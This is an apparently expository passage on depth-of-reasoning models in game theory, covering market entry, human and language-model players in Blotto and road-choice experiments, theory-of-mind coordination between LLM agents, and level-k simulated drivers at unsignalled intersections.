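Kader and Lee found a seemingly opposite result. In their ten-round guessing game, where players learned the average and the target after each round, groups of copies lowered their numbers from round to round, and all the models except Gemini 1.5 came close to zero by the end. The models were larger and the game was different, so both results can be right. Guesses can also fall without any increase in depth of reasoning. If every copy starts at 50 and then repeats the previous round's target, the guesses fall to about 1.3 by the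 tenth round, even though no copy has considered what the others are thinking.

### A contest in which one depth paid

The most direct comparison of people and models comes from a tournament in late 2025, described in *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026). It used a version of Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing forces between battlefields. Two candidates each distribute 100 campaign trips over nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. Every strategy played every other one.

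The natural level-0 strategy is an even split, with 11 trips to each state and one to spare. A level-1 player gives up one state and uses its trips to outbid the even split in the other eight. Each further level gives up one more state. A level-4 player concentrates on five states, a bare majority, and can put 19 trips into each with 5 left over. This beats any of the more even allocations by five states to four. Going beyond level 4 is risky because a level-5 player has given up the majority and can win only by also picking up a state that the opponent has neglected.

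The results followed this logic. About half of the roughly 200 human entries were level-4, and these scored 34 to 44 points more than level-0 entries in each of three tournaments. Levels 1 to 3 had no reliable advantage over level-0. Entries beyond level-4 had a modest advantage when only people took part, but none once language models joined.

In the third tournament, 207 human strategies met 207 from language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. People took all top ten places. Only 19 percent of the models' strategies were level-4, compared with 48 percent of the human ones, and 27 percent were level-0, compared with 7 percent. The models also tended to use the same few numbers, and 43 percent of their allocations to individual states ended in the digit 1, probably because 11 is the even split. The best models still did reasonably well, with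 Gemini 2.5 Pro averaging 294 points out of a possible 413, though tenth place required 340.

The participants knew that language models would enter the second and third tournaments and could submit a new strategy for each, but they changed very little. Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people treated the models much like human competitors. The students, however, lowered their guesses against ChatGPT and Claude. The tournaments offered weaker incentives, since the prizes were mostly signed books, and the players also had less reason to adapt. In a guessing game, the best number changes whenever the others' likely guesses change. In the tournaments, a level-4 allocation beat all the shallower ones, so it remained a good choice whether the shallow opponents were people or programs.

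## Deciding who enters a market without an agreement

In the *market entry game*, firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market, and they can't talk or take turns. Entering is profitable only if the number of entrants stays within the market's capacity. Unlike the election contest, this game has no plan that works against almost any opponent, because whichever choice looks best becomes a bad one once enough firms make it.

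Camerer and colleagues ran a version with four groups of twelve students. Students who entered earned $1 each if there was room for all the entrants and nothing otherwise, while those who stayed out always earned 50 cents. Each group played five rounds, with room for 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 entrants, and learned no results between rounds.

Suppose there is room for four. If exactly four students enter, nobody gains by changing their choice, because an entrant who left would get 50 cents instead of $1, and a fifth entrant would get nothing instead of 50 cents. But there are 495 ways to pick four students out of twelve, and the students have no way of knowing which one to use. They could also randomise, and in the equilibrium where they all use the same probability, each enters about 32 percent of the time. On average this nearly fills the market, but exactly four enter in only 24 percent of rounds,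 and in 34 percent too many enter and every entrant earns nothing.

People coordinate surprisingly well in market-entry games. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran pilot experiments and found entry so close to the predicted rates that he wrote in 1988, "to a psychologist, it looks like magic." Crawford and colleagues also note that the number of entrants tends to be closer to capacity than it would be if everyone randomised as the equilibrium prescribes. *The Coordination Gap* (2026), summarising a 1998 experiment, reports that total entry in repeated play settles near the efficient level even though individuals remain hard to predict.

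### A market with room for 30 percent

The cognitive hierarchy model offers an explanation of how firms decide who enters a market without an agreement. In one example, the market has room for 30 percent of a very large number of firms, which use an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning. A firm that uses at least one step enters if it expects fewer than 30 percent of the firms to enter.

| Level | Share of firms | Entry it expects | What it does |
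|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | makes no prediction | enters half the time |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | stays out |
| 2 | 25% | 20% | enters |
| 3 | 13% | 45% | stays out |
| 4 | 5% | 39% | stays out |
| 5 | 1% | 37% | stays out |

Level-2 firms believe that 40 percent of the others are level-0 and the rest are level-1. They expect half of the level-0 firms and none of the level-1 firms to enter, which is 20 percent of the others, so they enter too. Level-3 firms foresee this, expect the market to be full, and stay out. Half of the level-0 firms and all of the level-2 firms enter, about 36 percent of all firms. Camerer and colleagues call the process "pseudo-sequential" because each level acts as if it were moving after the levels below it.

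How many firms enter depends on the mix of reasoning levels. Nobody would enter if every firm were level-1, but all of them would if every firm were level-2 and held the same beliefs as in the table, because each would expect a third of the market's capacity to be free.

Even with the mixture, too many firms enter (36 percent), and under the experiment's payoffs every entrant earns nothing. The level-2 firms bear most of the loss because they entered expecting only 20 percent to do so. The level-1 firms were about as wrong, but they stayed out because they expected 50 percent to enter.

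Repeating the calculation for other capacities gives the following totals.

| Room in the market | 10% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted entry | 11% | 36% | 41% | 59% | 64% | 89% |

Entry rises with capacity, but too many firms enter small markets and too few enter large ones. Camerer and colleagues report both errors in their data. A strict level-k model with the same shares does worse because it predicts 41 percent entry at every capacity below one half and 59 percent at every capacity above it.

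The value of 1.5 is useful as an illustration, but it does not fit the entry experiment, where the best estimate was 0.73, with a 95 percent interval from 0.42 to 1.07. With that estimate, the model described entry much better than the equilibrium did, with about a tenth of the squared error. When the researchers instead used the average depth from their other games to predict entry, the model's error was 0.0046, only slightly below the equilibrium's 0.0049.

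### Chance, noise and mixed depths

An average depth of 0.73 also implies that 48 percent of the players are level-0 and choose at random. This makes the explanation hard to distinguish from *noisy choice*, in which people roughly know which option is better and make more mistakes when mistakes lose them less. Random choice by some players and frequent mistakes by all players both pull entry towards one half, which produces too many entrants in small markets and too few in large ones. Crawford and colleagues add that such mistakes could smooth out the jump in the strict level-k model. We therefore can't tell from total entry alone which explanation is right.

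Randomised equilibrium play is easier to tell apart from mixed depths when there are only two firms. In an example that Crawford and colleagues analyse, the market has room for one. A lone entrant earns *a*, which is greater than 1, the firm that stays out earns 1, and both earn nothing if they make the same choice. In the randomised equilibrium, each firm enters with probability *a*/(1 + *a*), so exactly one enters with probability

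$$\frac{2a}{(1+a)^2}$$

If *a* is 9, firms that deliberately randomise each enter 90 percent of the time and divide the market successfully in only 18 percent of encounters. If level-0 firms are assumed to choose at random, firms at odd levels enter and firms at even levels stay out, whatever the value of *a*. When odd and even levels are equally common, the firms succeed half the time. The advantage of mixed reasoning depths over randomising therefore grows with the value of the market.

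Crawford and colleagues regard this success as accidental but statistically predictable. No firm tries to coordinate, but the firms that reason more deeply adjust to what they expect the shallower ones to do. The researchers also concede that people's choices often respond to the size of the prize, while strict level-k choices here do not.

### What keeps the division in place

The 36 percent in the worked example is not yet a convention, because each level-2 firm would earn more by staying out. If the firms meet again, they can correct this without reasoning about one another. *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games* (2026) describes a learning rule from work by Ido Erev and Amnon Rapoport, in which each firm has a tendency to enter and a tendency to stay out, and its latest payoff changes them. Losses in an overcrowded market make entrants less likely to enter again.

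*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) cites earlier work showing that learning from results sorts a population into some who always go and others who always stay away. If the number who go matches capacity, this is a convention, and an observer could not tell it from one that began with people reasoning at different depths. Depth of reasoning may still have decided who got in first. However, the paper also cites an experiment in which human players kept overshooting in both directions and rarely settled into an equilibrium. Learning from results also can't explain Camerer and colleagues' experiment, because the students in it saw no results.

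Over a longer period, success could change the mix of reasoning depths. Dale Stahl built an early model of this in 1993, in which levels compete and some level-0 players have a fixed action from the start. In *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (2009), Mohlin objects that everyone in this approach plays one game over and over, so it can't explain how people come to behave as they do in games they have never seen. Mohlin's own model uses the cognitive hierarchy. Players meet in random pairs, and a level's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average.

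Whether different depths survive together then depends on the game:

- Where players gain by choosing differently, as in the two-firm market, no population with a single level is stable. If everyone makes the same choice, a rare type that makes the other choice earns more and spreads. The population ends up at a mixture of levels whose overall behaviour matches the randomised equilibrium.
- Where players gain by matching, all levels above 0 choose the same action and earn the same. Level-0 dies out and the other levels keep their original proportions.
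- Where players gain by undercutting each other slightly, as when two people name prices and the lower one wins a bonus, shallow levels die out. Only those deep enough to reach the equilibrium survive.

The third result can reverse if deeper players recognise shallower ones. Two deep players who meet undercut each other until neither can go lower. A deep player who meets a shallow one makes a less destructive choice, and the shallow player may earn more as a result. Mohlin leaves out the effort of thinking, which would favour the shallow levels further.

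The starting mix of levels can also decide which level fills which role. In one of Mohlin's examples, two players who both pick option B lose 2 each, two who both pick C lose 1 each, and two who differ lose nothing. A third option is always worse, and only level-0 picks it, so level-0 disappears. Level-1 picks C and level-2 picks B. Level-3 picks whichever option loses less on average, given the shares of level-1 and level-2. If level-2 starts out more than half as common as level-1, level-3 joins level-1 on C, and level-2 ends up as one third of the population. Otherwise level-3 joins level-2 on B, and level-1 ends up as two thirds. In both cases a third of the players end up choosing B, so an outsider would see the same convention even though different levels fill the roles.

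The published version, Mohlin (2012), *Evolution of theories of mind*, extends the analysis to players who reason from the average of past play instead of from random choice. These results apply to pairs of players. A market with many firms would need its own proof, although differing from the crowd is an advantage there in the same way.

### Telephone companies after 1996

Real firms faced an entry game when the Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened US local telephone markets to competition. In *Who Thinks about the Competition?*, Goldfarb and Xiao (2011) used managers' choices of which markets to enter to estimate how deeply they reasoned about rivals. As Crawford and colleagues describe the method, a level-0 manager decides as if the firm would have the market to itself, a level-1 manager assumes that all rivals are level-0, and higher-level managers expect rivals to be a mix of lower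 levels.

More experienced and better-educated managers tended to enter markets with fewer competitors. Their firms were more likely to survive, and the survivors had higher revenues. The cognitive hierarchy model fitted the 1998 entry decisions much better than an equilibrium with random errors did, but by 2002 the difference was slight and the estimated depth of reasoning had risen. These changes would be expected if limited reasoning matters most in new situations, but the average depth could have risen without any manager learning. In an earlier version of the study, Goldfarb and Xiao found that firms with low estimates were more likely to leave the industry early, which would raise the average among those that remained.

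Avi Goldfarb and Botao Yang's study of 2,233 internet providers deciding whether to offer faster modems in 1997 supports the idea less clearly. The estimated average depth of reasoning was 2.67, and managers estimated to reason more deeply were less likely to adopt the new technology, apparently because they expected more competition. But the depth-of-reasoning model fitted the data no better than an equilibrium model with errors.

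Crawford and colleagues raise an objection that applies to both studies. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a firm that reasons more deeply always understands its rivals more accurately, so the method almost has to classify a firm that chooses well as a deep reasoner. The method can't identify a firm that reasons many steps ahead but overestimates everyone else. Goldfarb and Xiao's estimates predict later success, which answers part of the objection, but good local information could produce the same pattern.

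### Copies of one model on two roads

No published experiment appears to have tested language models in the classic market entry game. The closest test is Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, in which 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads every day. If *n* of *N* drivers use a road, the trip takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, which is 60 minutes when the drivers split evenly and 100 when they all take the same road.

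Suppose a level-0 driver repeats yesterday's choice. A level-1 driver then takes the road that was emptier yesterday, and a level-2 driver, expecting everyone to switch to that road, takes the other one. When the agents knew only their own past trips, almost all of them behaved like level-1. Nearly all switched roads every day, so the crowd moved with them and the average trip took 96 minutes. Other agents received a daily tip naming the emptier road, with a warning that many drivers might switch to it. They behaved like level-2, and about 96 percent stayed on the same road. Their trips took 95 minutes, although a driver who switched alone could have arrived in about 26. All ten groups were still stuck after 100 rounds. Nearly every driver would have gained by leaving, so the pattern was not a convention.

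Ezaki and colleagues did not estimate the agents' levels of reasoning. Most of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers, but those reasons may not reflect how the agents chose. Still, the outcome matches what the entry calculation predicts for agents who all reason to the same depth. With the tip alone, the agents split more evenly and averaged 64 minutes.

People's choices stayed varied with or without the warning, and in both cases twelve groups of 20 averaged 62 minutes, the same as independent coin flips would give. However, some people consistently took the road that had been emptier and others consistently avoided it. How often each person took it varied nearly three times as much as it would have if everyone had randomised with the same probability. Of 119 people who received the warning and described their strategy afterwards, 38 said they usually took the faster-looking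 road, and 47 said they took the other because they expected people to switch. That looks like a mixture of reasoning depths, although people's memories of their own reasoning are weak evidence.

The loss of variety among the agents was avoidable. In groups of 20 that otherwise received yesterday's travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes with no warning, 65 when only five agents were warned, and 95 when all of them were. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also became less likely to take the emptier road after the warning, but never got stuck as completely. Allowing GPT-5.4 mini to reason before answering lowered its average to 70–75 minutes. More capable models don't necessarily do better. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning.

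Agents that learn without modelling others can fail in the same game. Ezaki and colleagues simulated drivers who favoured the road with the lower estimated travel time. The drivers split almost evenly when each learned from their own trips, but swung from road to road when they all saw the same travel times.

Mixing different models might restore the variety, but the evidence is divided. In Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, agents earned a reward for giving a different answer from their partner's, and pairs of different models gave the same answer less often than pairs of copies. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, let seven small language models compete for a shared resource. When there was room for fewer than half of them, a mixture of models overloaded it more often than identical agents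 that each decided independently at random. That comparison favours the random agents, because Johnson had set their odds to match the capacity. Identical agents that learned from results did worst.

Mori and Johnson tested larger models in the *El Farol problem*, in which three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to go to a bar with limited room, and staying home pays off if the bar is overfull. Groups of smaller models overcrowded the bar in 54 percent of rounds and groups of larger ones in 73 percent, though the two sets of runs also differed in other ways. As a benchmark, Mori and Johnson use agents who flip coins weighted to match the bar's capacity, which leads to overcrowding in 26 to 31 percent of rounds. But the prompts told the models to maximise their own payoffs, and this benchmark better suits the goals of whoever runs the bar. If the models had randomised according to the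 equilibrium for their payoffs, they would have overcrowded the bar in 50 percent of rounds with three agents and one place, and in 57 percent with four agents and two places. The smaller models therefore did about as well as equilibrium players, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

Ezaki and colleagues also tested people and agents together in groups of 20, with the warning in force. The agents kept avoiding the emptier road, and the people increasingly took it. With 5 agents and 15 people, both averaged about 61 minutes. With 15 agents and 5 people, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80.

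The people benefited from the agents' predictable mistake, but this wasn't exploitation, because each person who took the emptier road also shortened the agents' trips. A group made up only of agents averaged 96 minutes. The people also didn't need to know how many of the players were AI agents. Their average guesses fell between 63 and 69 percent, whether the true share was 25, 50 or 75 percent.

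## Pairs of language-model agents that must choose different actions

The agents' depth of reasoning in the two-road experiment was open to interpretation. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* by building agents that reason to a fixed depth and testing them in pairs. The agents in each pair share every reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

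All the agents run on the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B, but the program around the model prompts it differently for each type of agent. For a ToM-0 agent, the program describes the situation and requests an action. For a ToM-1 agent, it first has the model predict what a ToM-0 partner would do, then adds the prediction to the description and requests the action that goes best with it. For a ToM-2 agent, the model predicts what a ToM-0 agent would do in the ToM-2 agent's place, then how a ToM-1 partner would respond to that, and then chooses its own action. Mu and colleagues stopped at the second order because people rarely seem to go further.

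The workflow sets how deeply each agent reasons about its partner. The program never prompts a ToM-0 agent with questions about its partner, even though the model could answer them. The experiment can therefore show what happens when agents with set depths are paired, but it doesn't measure how deeply a language model reasons without such a workflow.

### Fifteen rounds from a failed start

In the simplest task, two agents choose A or B at the same time. They get 5 points each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. A game lasts 15 rounds, so each agent can earn at most 75 points. Each agent remembers only the previous round. Every game begins as if the agents had just made the same choice, because with a random start about half the pairs would differ by luck and then keep their choices.

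Suppose both agents have just chosen A. A ToM-0 agent has seen its partner choose A, so it chooses B. Two ToM-0 agents therefore both switch to B, then both switch back to A, and continue like this to the end. A ToM-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. Two ToM-1 agents therefore both keep choosing A.

When a ToM-0 agent meets a ToM-1 agent, the ToM-0 agent switches, the ToM-1 agent stays, and they score. Neither has a reason to act differently in the next round, so they have a convention after one move. A ToM-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches, as a ToM-0 agent does. It succeeds with a ToM-1 partner and fails with the others.

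Mu and colleagues call the failing pairs "misaligned", a slightly confusing name because both agents in each pair reason to the same depth. They blame overthinking for the failure of two ToM-1 agents, but two ToM-0 agents, which don't reason about each other at all, do just as badly.

The researchers ran each pairing 30 times. The table gives averages, combining the two seating orders when the paired agents differ. The first two columns show points (more is better), and the others show the number of steps needed (fewer is better).

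| Pair | One-round memory | Longer memory | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToM-0 and ToM-0 | 0 | 12 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100 |
| ToM-1 and ToM-1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96 |
| ToM-2 and ToM-2 | 0 | 12 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 84 |
| ToM-0 and ToM-2 | 0 | 19 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 97 |
| ToM-0 and ToM-1 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 44 |
| ToM-1 and ToM-2 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 50 |

The first column follows the odd-even rule from the crossing perfectly, but its thirty runs are little better evidence than one, because Mu and colleagues set the model's randomness very low (a temperature of 0.1) and the scores didn't vary at all. The result also follows from the definitions, so the experiment adds only that Llama carries out the prescribed steps reliably.

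With a longer memory, each agent sees how often its partner has chosen each option. When partners alternate between A and B, their counts even out, so neither agent has an imbalance to react to, and the model's small remaining randomness occasionally leads them to choose different options. Two ToM-1 agents never switch options, so their counts stay unequal, and they still score 0.

The other tasks are less artificial. On the grids, two agents must reach separate goals without entering the same square or swapping places. In the narrower second grid, one agent must step away from its own goal to let the other through. In *Overcooked*, a cooking video game that researchers often use to test cooperation, the agents put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup, and serve it. A failed run counts as the maximum number of steps, which is 30 on the grids and 100 in *Overcooked*. Two ToM-0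 agents never served a soup within 100 steps, while a ToM-0 agent and a ToM-1 agent needed about 44.

### Estimating the partner's order

An agent that meets an unfamiliar partner doesn't know which order to choose. Mu and colleagues therefore built an adaptive agent, which keeps three hypothetical partners in mind: a ToM-0, a ToM-1 and a ToM-2. At every step, it does the following:

1. It asks what each hypothetical partner would do now.
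2. It picks one of the three predictions, based on how accurate each hypothetical partner has been so far.
3. It chooses the action that goes best with that prediction.
4. It observes what the real partner did and records which predictions were wrong.

The researchers tried two methods for the second step. *Follow-the-Leader* always trusts the hypothetical partner with the fewest errors. *Hedge* draws one at random and favours those with fewer errors. If m(k) is the number of errors that the ToM-k partner has made, Hedge picks it with probability

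$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-m(k)}}{e^{-m(0)} + e^{-m(1)} + e^{-m(2)}}$$

If only the ToM-1 partner has made an error, for example, the probabilities for the three orders are 42, 16 and 42 percent.

One of the Overcooked games shows how the adaptive agent's estimate of its partner changes. For the first four steps, the cooks don't get in each other's way, so the adaptive agent learns nothing about its partner's ToM level. At step 5, both head for the pot. A ToM-0 partner tries to enter the same square, while a ToM-1 partner stays put to let the other pass. At step 6, the adaptive agent gives way to a ToM-0 partner and goes ahead of a ToM-1 partner.

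Follow-the-Leader and Hedge both work well with partners of a fixed order. In the two-option game, Follow-the-Leader scored 75 with ToM-0 and ToM-2 partners and 70 with ToM-1 partners, a difference of one lost round. This fits an agent that first assumes its partner is ToM-0 and corrects itself after one failure. Hedge scored between 70 and 73 because it sometimes acts against its own evidence.

### Two adaptive agents together

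When both agents are adaptive, Follow-the-Leader scores 0. Suppose both agents have just chosen A and both assume a ToM-0 partner. Each expects the other to switch, so both stay with A. A ToM-1 agent would also have stayed, so each now takes the other for ToM-1, expects it to stay again, and switches to B. All three hypothetical partners have now made one error each, so both agents return to assuming ToM-0 and the cycle repeats.

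Each agent always explains the last round correctly but mispredicts the next, because acting on its estimate changes what it is estimating, and its partner makes the same adjustment at the same time. Follow-the-Leader has strong mathematical guarantees only when the partner's behaviour is stable.

Two Hedge agents averaged 68 points, because each makes its own random draw. In the first round, two of the three hypothetical partners predict a switch, so each agent stays with probability 2/3 and switches with probability 1/3. The chance that the agents differ is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/9. If that chance stayed constant, a pair would fail 1.25 times on average before succeeding and would score about 69, close to the actual result. Once the agents have differed, all three hypothetical partners predict that the other will repeat its choice, so the agents keep succeeding.

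Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that two agents who draw independently from the same probabilities over K options choose differently with probability at most 1 − 1/K. For two options the limit is one half, which a coin flip reaches. Two agents who flip coins until they differ, and then repeat their choices, lose one round on average and score 70. A coin-flipper also averages 70 with each of the fixed partners. In this game, estimating the partner's order therefore gains at most one round in fifteen over coin-flipping, which involves no theory of mind.

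The other tasks are a fairer test, since most random moves are useless in the Overcooked kitchen. On the two grids, pairs of Follow-the-Leader agents took 21 and 27 steps on average, while pairs of Hedge agents took 8 and 9. In Overcooked, both kinds of pair needed about 51 steps. The failure between two adaptive agents therefore seems to depend on how closely a task keeps them in identical situations.

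### Where alignment matters less

Mu and colleagues expected the partner's order to matter less when several replies work equally well and when the agents behave less consistently. They tested both ideas together, using a game with three options and a temperature of 0.9. With one-round memory, misaligned pairs now averaged between 40 and 66 points, and aligned pairs between 46 and 74. Two agents choosing at random every round would average 50.

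A ToM-0 and a ToM-1 agent still scored about 74. A ToM-0 agent avoids whatever its partner chose last, so a ToM-1 partner that repeats its choice will differ from it whichever of the other two options the ToM-0 agent picks. ToM-1 and ToM-2 agents coordinate less reliably, because a ToM-1 agent that expects its partner to choose B can choose A or C, and the ToM-2 agent has to guess which. This pair averaged 46.5 with the ToM-1 agent as player one, lower than four of the five misaligned pairings, and 61 with the ToM-2 agent as player one. The number of options and the temperature were changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

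They also included two Overcooked players that are not language models: Greedy, a planning program, and PBT, which learned the game by reinforcement learning in a population of other agents. In mixed pairings, the adaptive agents needed 48 or 49 steps on average and the fixed-order agents between 56 and 65. PBT also needed 49, so the adaptive agents roughly matched a player trained for the game, and their results varied less from run to run.

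The adaptive agents mostly classified both programs as ToM-0, so Mu and colleagues conclude that neither program really models its partner. That conclusion seems premature for PBT, because Hedge's average weights for it were 0.55 on ToM-0 and 0.36 on ToM-2, and those two orders often choose the same action.

### Newer models without a prescribed depth

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment with a newer model. The closest to a replication is a study by Yuan and colleagues, who argue against the approach. They had two copies of Qwen 3.5, a 2026 model with 35 billion parameters, take eight targets within ten steps. In one setting, a target counted only if exactly one agent picked it, and in another, only if both picked it in the same step.

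Agents that only looked at the scene succeeded in 41 percent of episodes when they had to divide the targets and in 97 percent when they had to meet. Predicting each other first raised their success at dividing the targets to 73 percent but lowered their success at meeting to 87 percent. The predictions were right more than 90 percent of the time when the agents had to meet, but only about 30 percent of the time when they had to divide the targets. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent predicting a copy of itself just reproduces its own reasoning.

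Yuan and colleagues' data can also be used to test Mu and colleagues' main claim, though they aren't presented that way. An agent that only looks at the scene resembles ToM-0, and one that predicts its partner resembles ToM-1. When one of each was paired, they divided the targets successfully in 97 percent of episodes with the predicting agent in one seat, but in only 74 percent with the seats swapped. The 97 percent result supports the value of aligned orders, but the 74 percent result is hardly better than what two predicting agents achieved. The comparison is loose, since these agents also revise their beliefs about each other after every step.

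Some recent models can choose different actions without a prescribed workflow. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had thirteen models play single rounds against copies of themselves, and told each model that its opponent was a copy. They scored results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for a Nash equilibrium. Games that required different actions were the hardest, and several small open models scored below −0.5 on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. That exceeds the limit Yuan and colleagues proved for copies with identical information in a single round, so the model must have used some difference between the two players, probably their positions as Player 1 and Player 2.

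Repeated moves also give agents a chance to recover. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested copies of Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 in a tunnel with one narrow square, where the agents had to swap ends. Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 0 percent of 50 runs and GPT-5.2 in 2 percent. On a bridge that collapses if both agents stay on it for more than one turn, they failed in 14 and 10 percent of runs, respectively.

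More reasoning did not reliably help. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, one agent sees a cat or a dog and its partner must guess which. The first agent can pay to reveal the animal, or switch a lamp on or off for free, but the two have never agreed on what the lamp means. Claude Opus 5 never revealed the animal in 100 trials at low reasoning effort, but did so in 74 percent of trials at high effort. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 to 0.9 as effort rose, although revealing the animal would have guaranteed 5. GPT-5.2 revealed it about 75 percent of the time, but only about 5 percent of the time after the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. It seems to have assumed that a copy would interpret the lamp the same way, but the copies did not agree.

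### Roles, rules and messages

Mu and colleagues gave their agents no way to communicate and nothing to tell them apart. Both restrictions are easy to lift in software, and a single bit of information may be enough for two agents to choose different actions. When Yuan and colleagues gave two agents identical descriptions and no randomness, the agents divided the targets in 0.7 percent of episodes. Naming them A0 and A1 raised the rate to 93 percent, and calling them leader and follower raised it to 100 percent. With a temperature of 1.0 but no names, the rate was only 11 percent.

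The names "leader" and "follower" worked only because the agents were also told how to use them. Yuan and colleagues instructed each agent to work out from the scene whether the task required meeting or dividing the targets, and then to act according to its role. Without such instructions, agents with these names completed no episode at temperature 0. Giving the same instructions to agents that also predicted each other raised their success rate from 73 to 89 percent when they had to divide the targets, but lowered it from 87 to 69 percent when they had to meet.

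*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) compared several remedies using the dining philosophers, a classic computer science problem. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all grab the fork on their left, nobody can eat. The table gives results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash when all the agents act at once.

| Remedy | Runs ending in deadlock | Meals per step |
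|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to vary the timing at random | 0% | 0.28 |
| Rule: even-numbered agents take the right fork first, odd-numbered agents the left | 0% | 0.73 |

A single round of messages hardly helps, because the agents announce their plans at the same time and cannot revise them. Three rounds solve the problem but require four to five times as many calls to the model. The seating rule can be stated in one paragraph, needs no extra calls and produces the most meals. Most of these figures come from only 20 runs, so the true deadlock rate could be as high as 16 percent even where no run deadlocked.

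The 5 percent for thinking about the others is surprising after Mu and colleagues' results, since five copies that reason alike should get stuck together. But the requirement is looser here, because a single agent that hesitates at the right moment can free the whole table, whereas agents in the two-option game must differ in every round to score.

Capable models sometimes invent a rule themselves. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) places agents in a ring, where each tries to show a different colour from its neighbours, with only two colours available. If they all switch at once, they loop forever, like two ToM-0 agents. OpenAI's o3 learned to wait a turn before switching, while the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano stayed stuck. In a few extra trials, GPT-5.1 proposed that the agent with the smallest identification number should switch and the rest should stay. This rule requires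 no estimate of how deeply the others reason, but it works only if the agents have identification numbers and all adopt it.

General advice can make agents fail more often. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short set of principles telling agents not to rely on arbitrary conventions, including any assignment of roles that the agents could just as well reverse. But agents can only solve the brittle bridge with such a convention, because one of them has to go first and nothing determines which. With the principles in the prompt, Grok's average score improved from −150 to −16 because the bridge stopped collapsing. However, its failures rose from 14 to 30 percent, as both agents now stood on the bank, each waiting for the other to go first.

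All the simple remedies require someone who can instruct both agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists wrong assumptions about other agents' knowledge, goals or behaviour among six ways a company's own agents can fail together. But a company sets up all its own agents, so it can number them and specify which goes first. Estimating how deeply a partner reasons makes more sense when the agents have different owners and no common rule.

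Running the two agents on different models can raise or lower their success rate. Across all of Yuan and colleagues' settings, two predicting agents on the same Qwen model succeeded in 71 percent of episodes. Success rose to 84 percent when one of them ran on Google's Gemma 4 instead, and fell to 66 percent when one ran on a smaller Qwen model.

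## Simulated cars at intersections without traffic lights

A carmaker can't assign turns to the people its self-driving car will meet, so it needs to know beforehand how the car copes with them. Proving a car's safety from its accident record would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, so engineers do much of the early testing in simulators. These tests need simulated drivers that react to the car, and several research groups have built them using the level-k model.

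*Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) did this for intersections without traffic lights. According to the federal figures it cites, almost 70 percent of deaths in US intersection accidents happen there.

### How a level becomes a driver

In the two-car crossing at the start, each driver chose once. A car in this simulator chooses one of six actions every quarter of a second: keep going, accelerate, brake, brake hard, turn left or turn right. It plans its next four actions, covering one second, but carries out only the first before planning again. There are 1,296 (6⁴) possible plans, few enough for a computer to check them all.

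The car gives each plan a score based on where it predicts all the cars will be after each step.

| What the car predicts | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Its collision zone (5 by 2 metres) overlaps another car's | −1,000 |
| It leaves the road | −500 |
| Its wider safety zone (8 by 2.4 metres) overlaps another car's | −100 |
| It enters the wrong lane | −50 |
| Each metre still to go to its target | −5 |
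| Each metre per second of speed | +1 |

Each step counts 20 percent less than the one before. The top speed is 5 metres per second, about 11 miles per hour. Driving straight ahead at that speed for the whole second, instead of standing still, earns about 56 points. A collision subtracts at least 512 points, even in the last step, so no car drives into a crash that it predicts and can avoid. One second is a short horizon, but it is also the time a car needs to brake hard from top speed to a stop.

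All the cars use the same scores, so a collision counts equally against a cautious car and an aggressive one. They differ only in what they predict the other cars will do.

A level-0 car picks its best plan assuming that every other car will stand still. If another car is approaching from the right and is still a few metres short of the crossing, the level-0 car treats it as parked there, out of the way, and drives on. A level-1 car assumes that all the others are level-0, predicts that they will drive on, and brakes. A level-2 car assumes that the others are level-1, predicts that they will brake, and drives on.

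Tian and colleagues describe their level-0 car as an aggressive driver who assumes that everyone else will yield. As at the two-car crossing, which level drives aggressively depends on how level-0 is defined. A level-0 car that expected others to keep their current speed would probably brake, and level-1 would then be the aggressive level.

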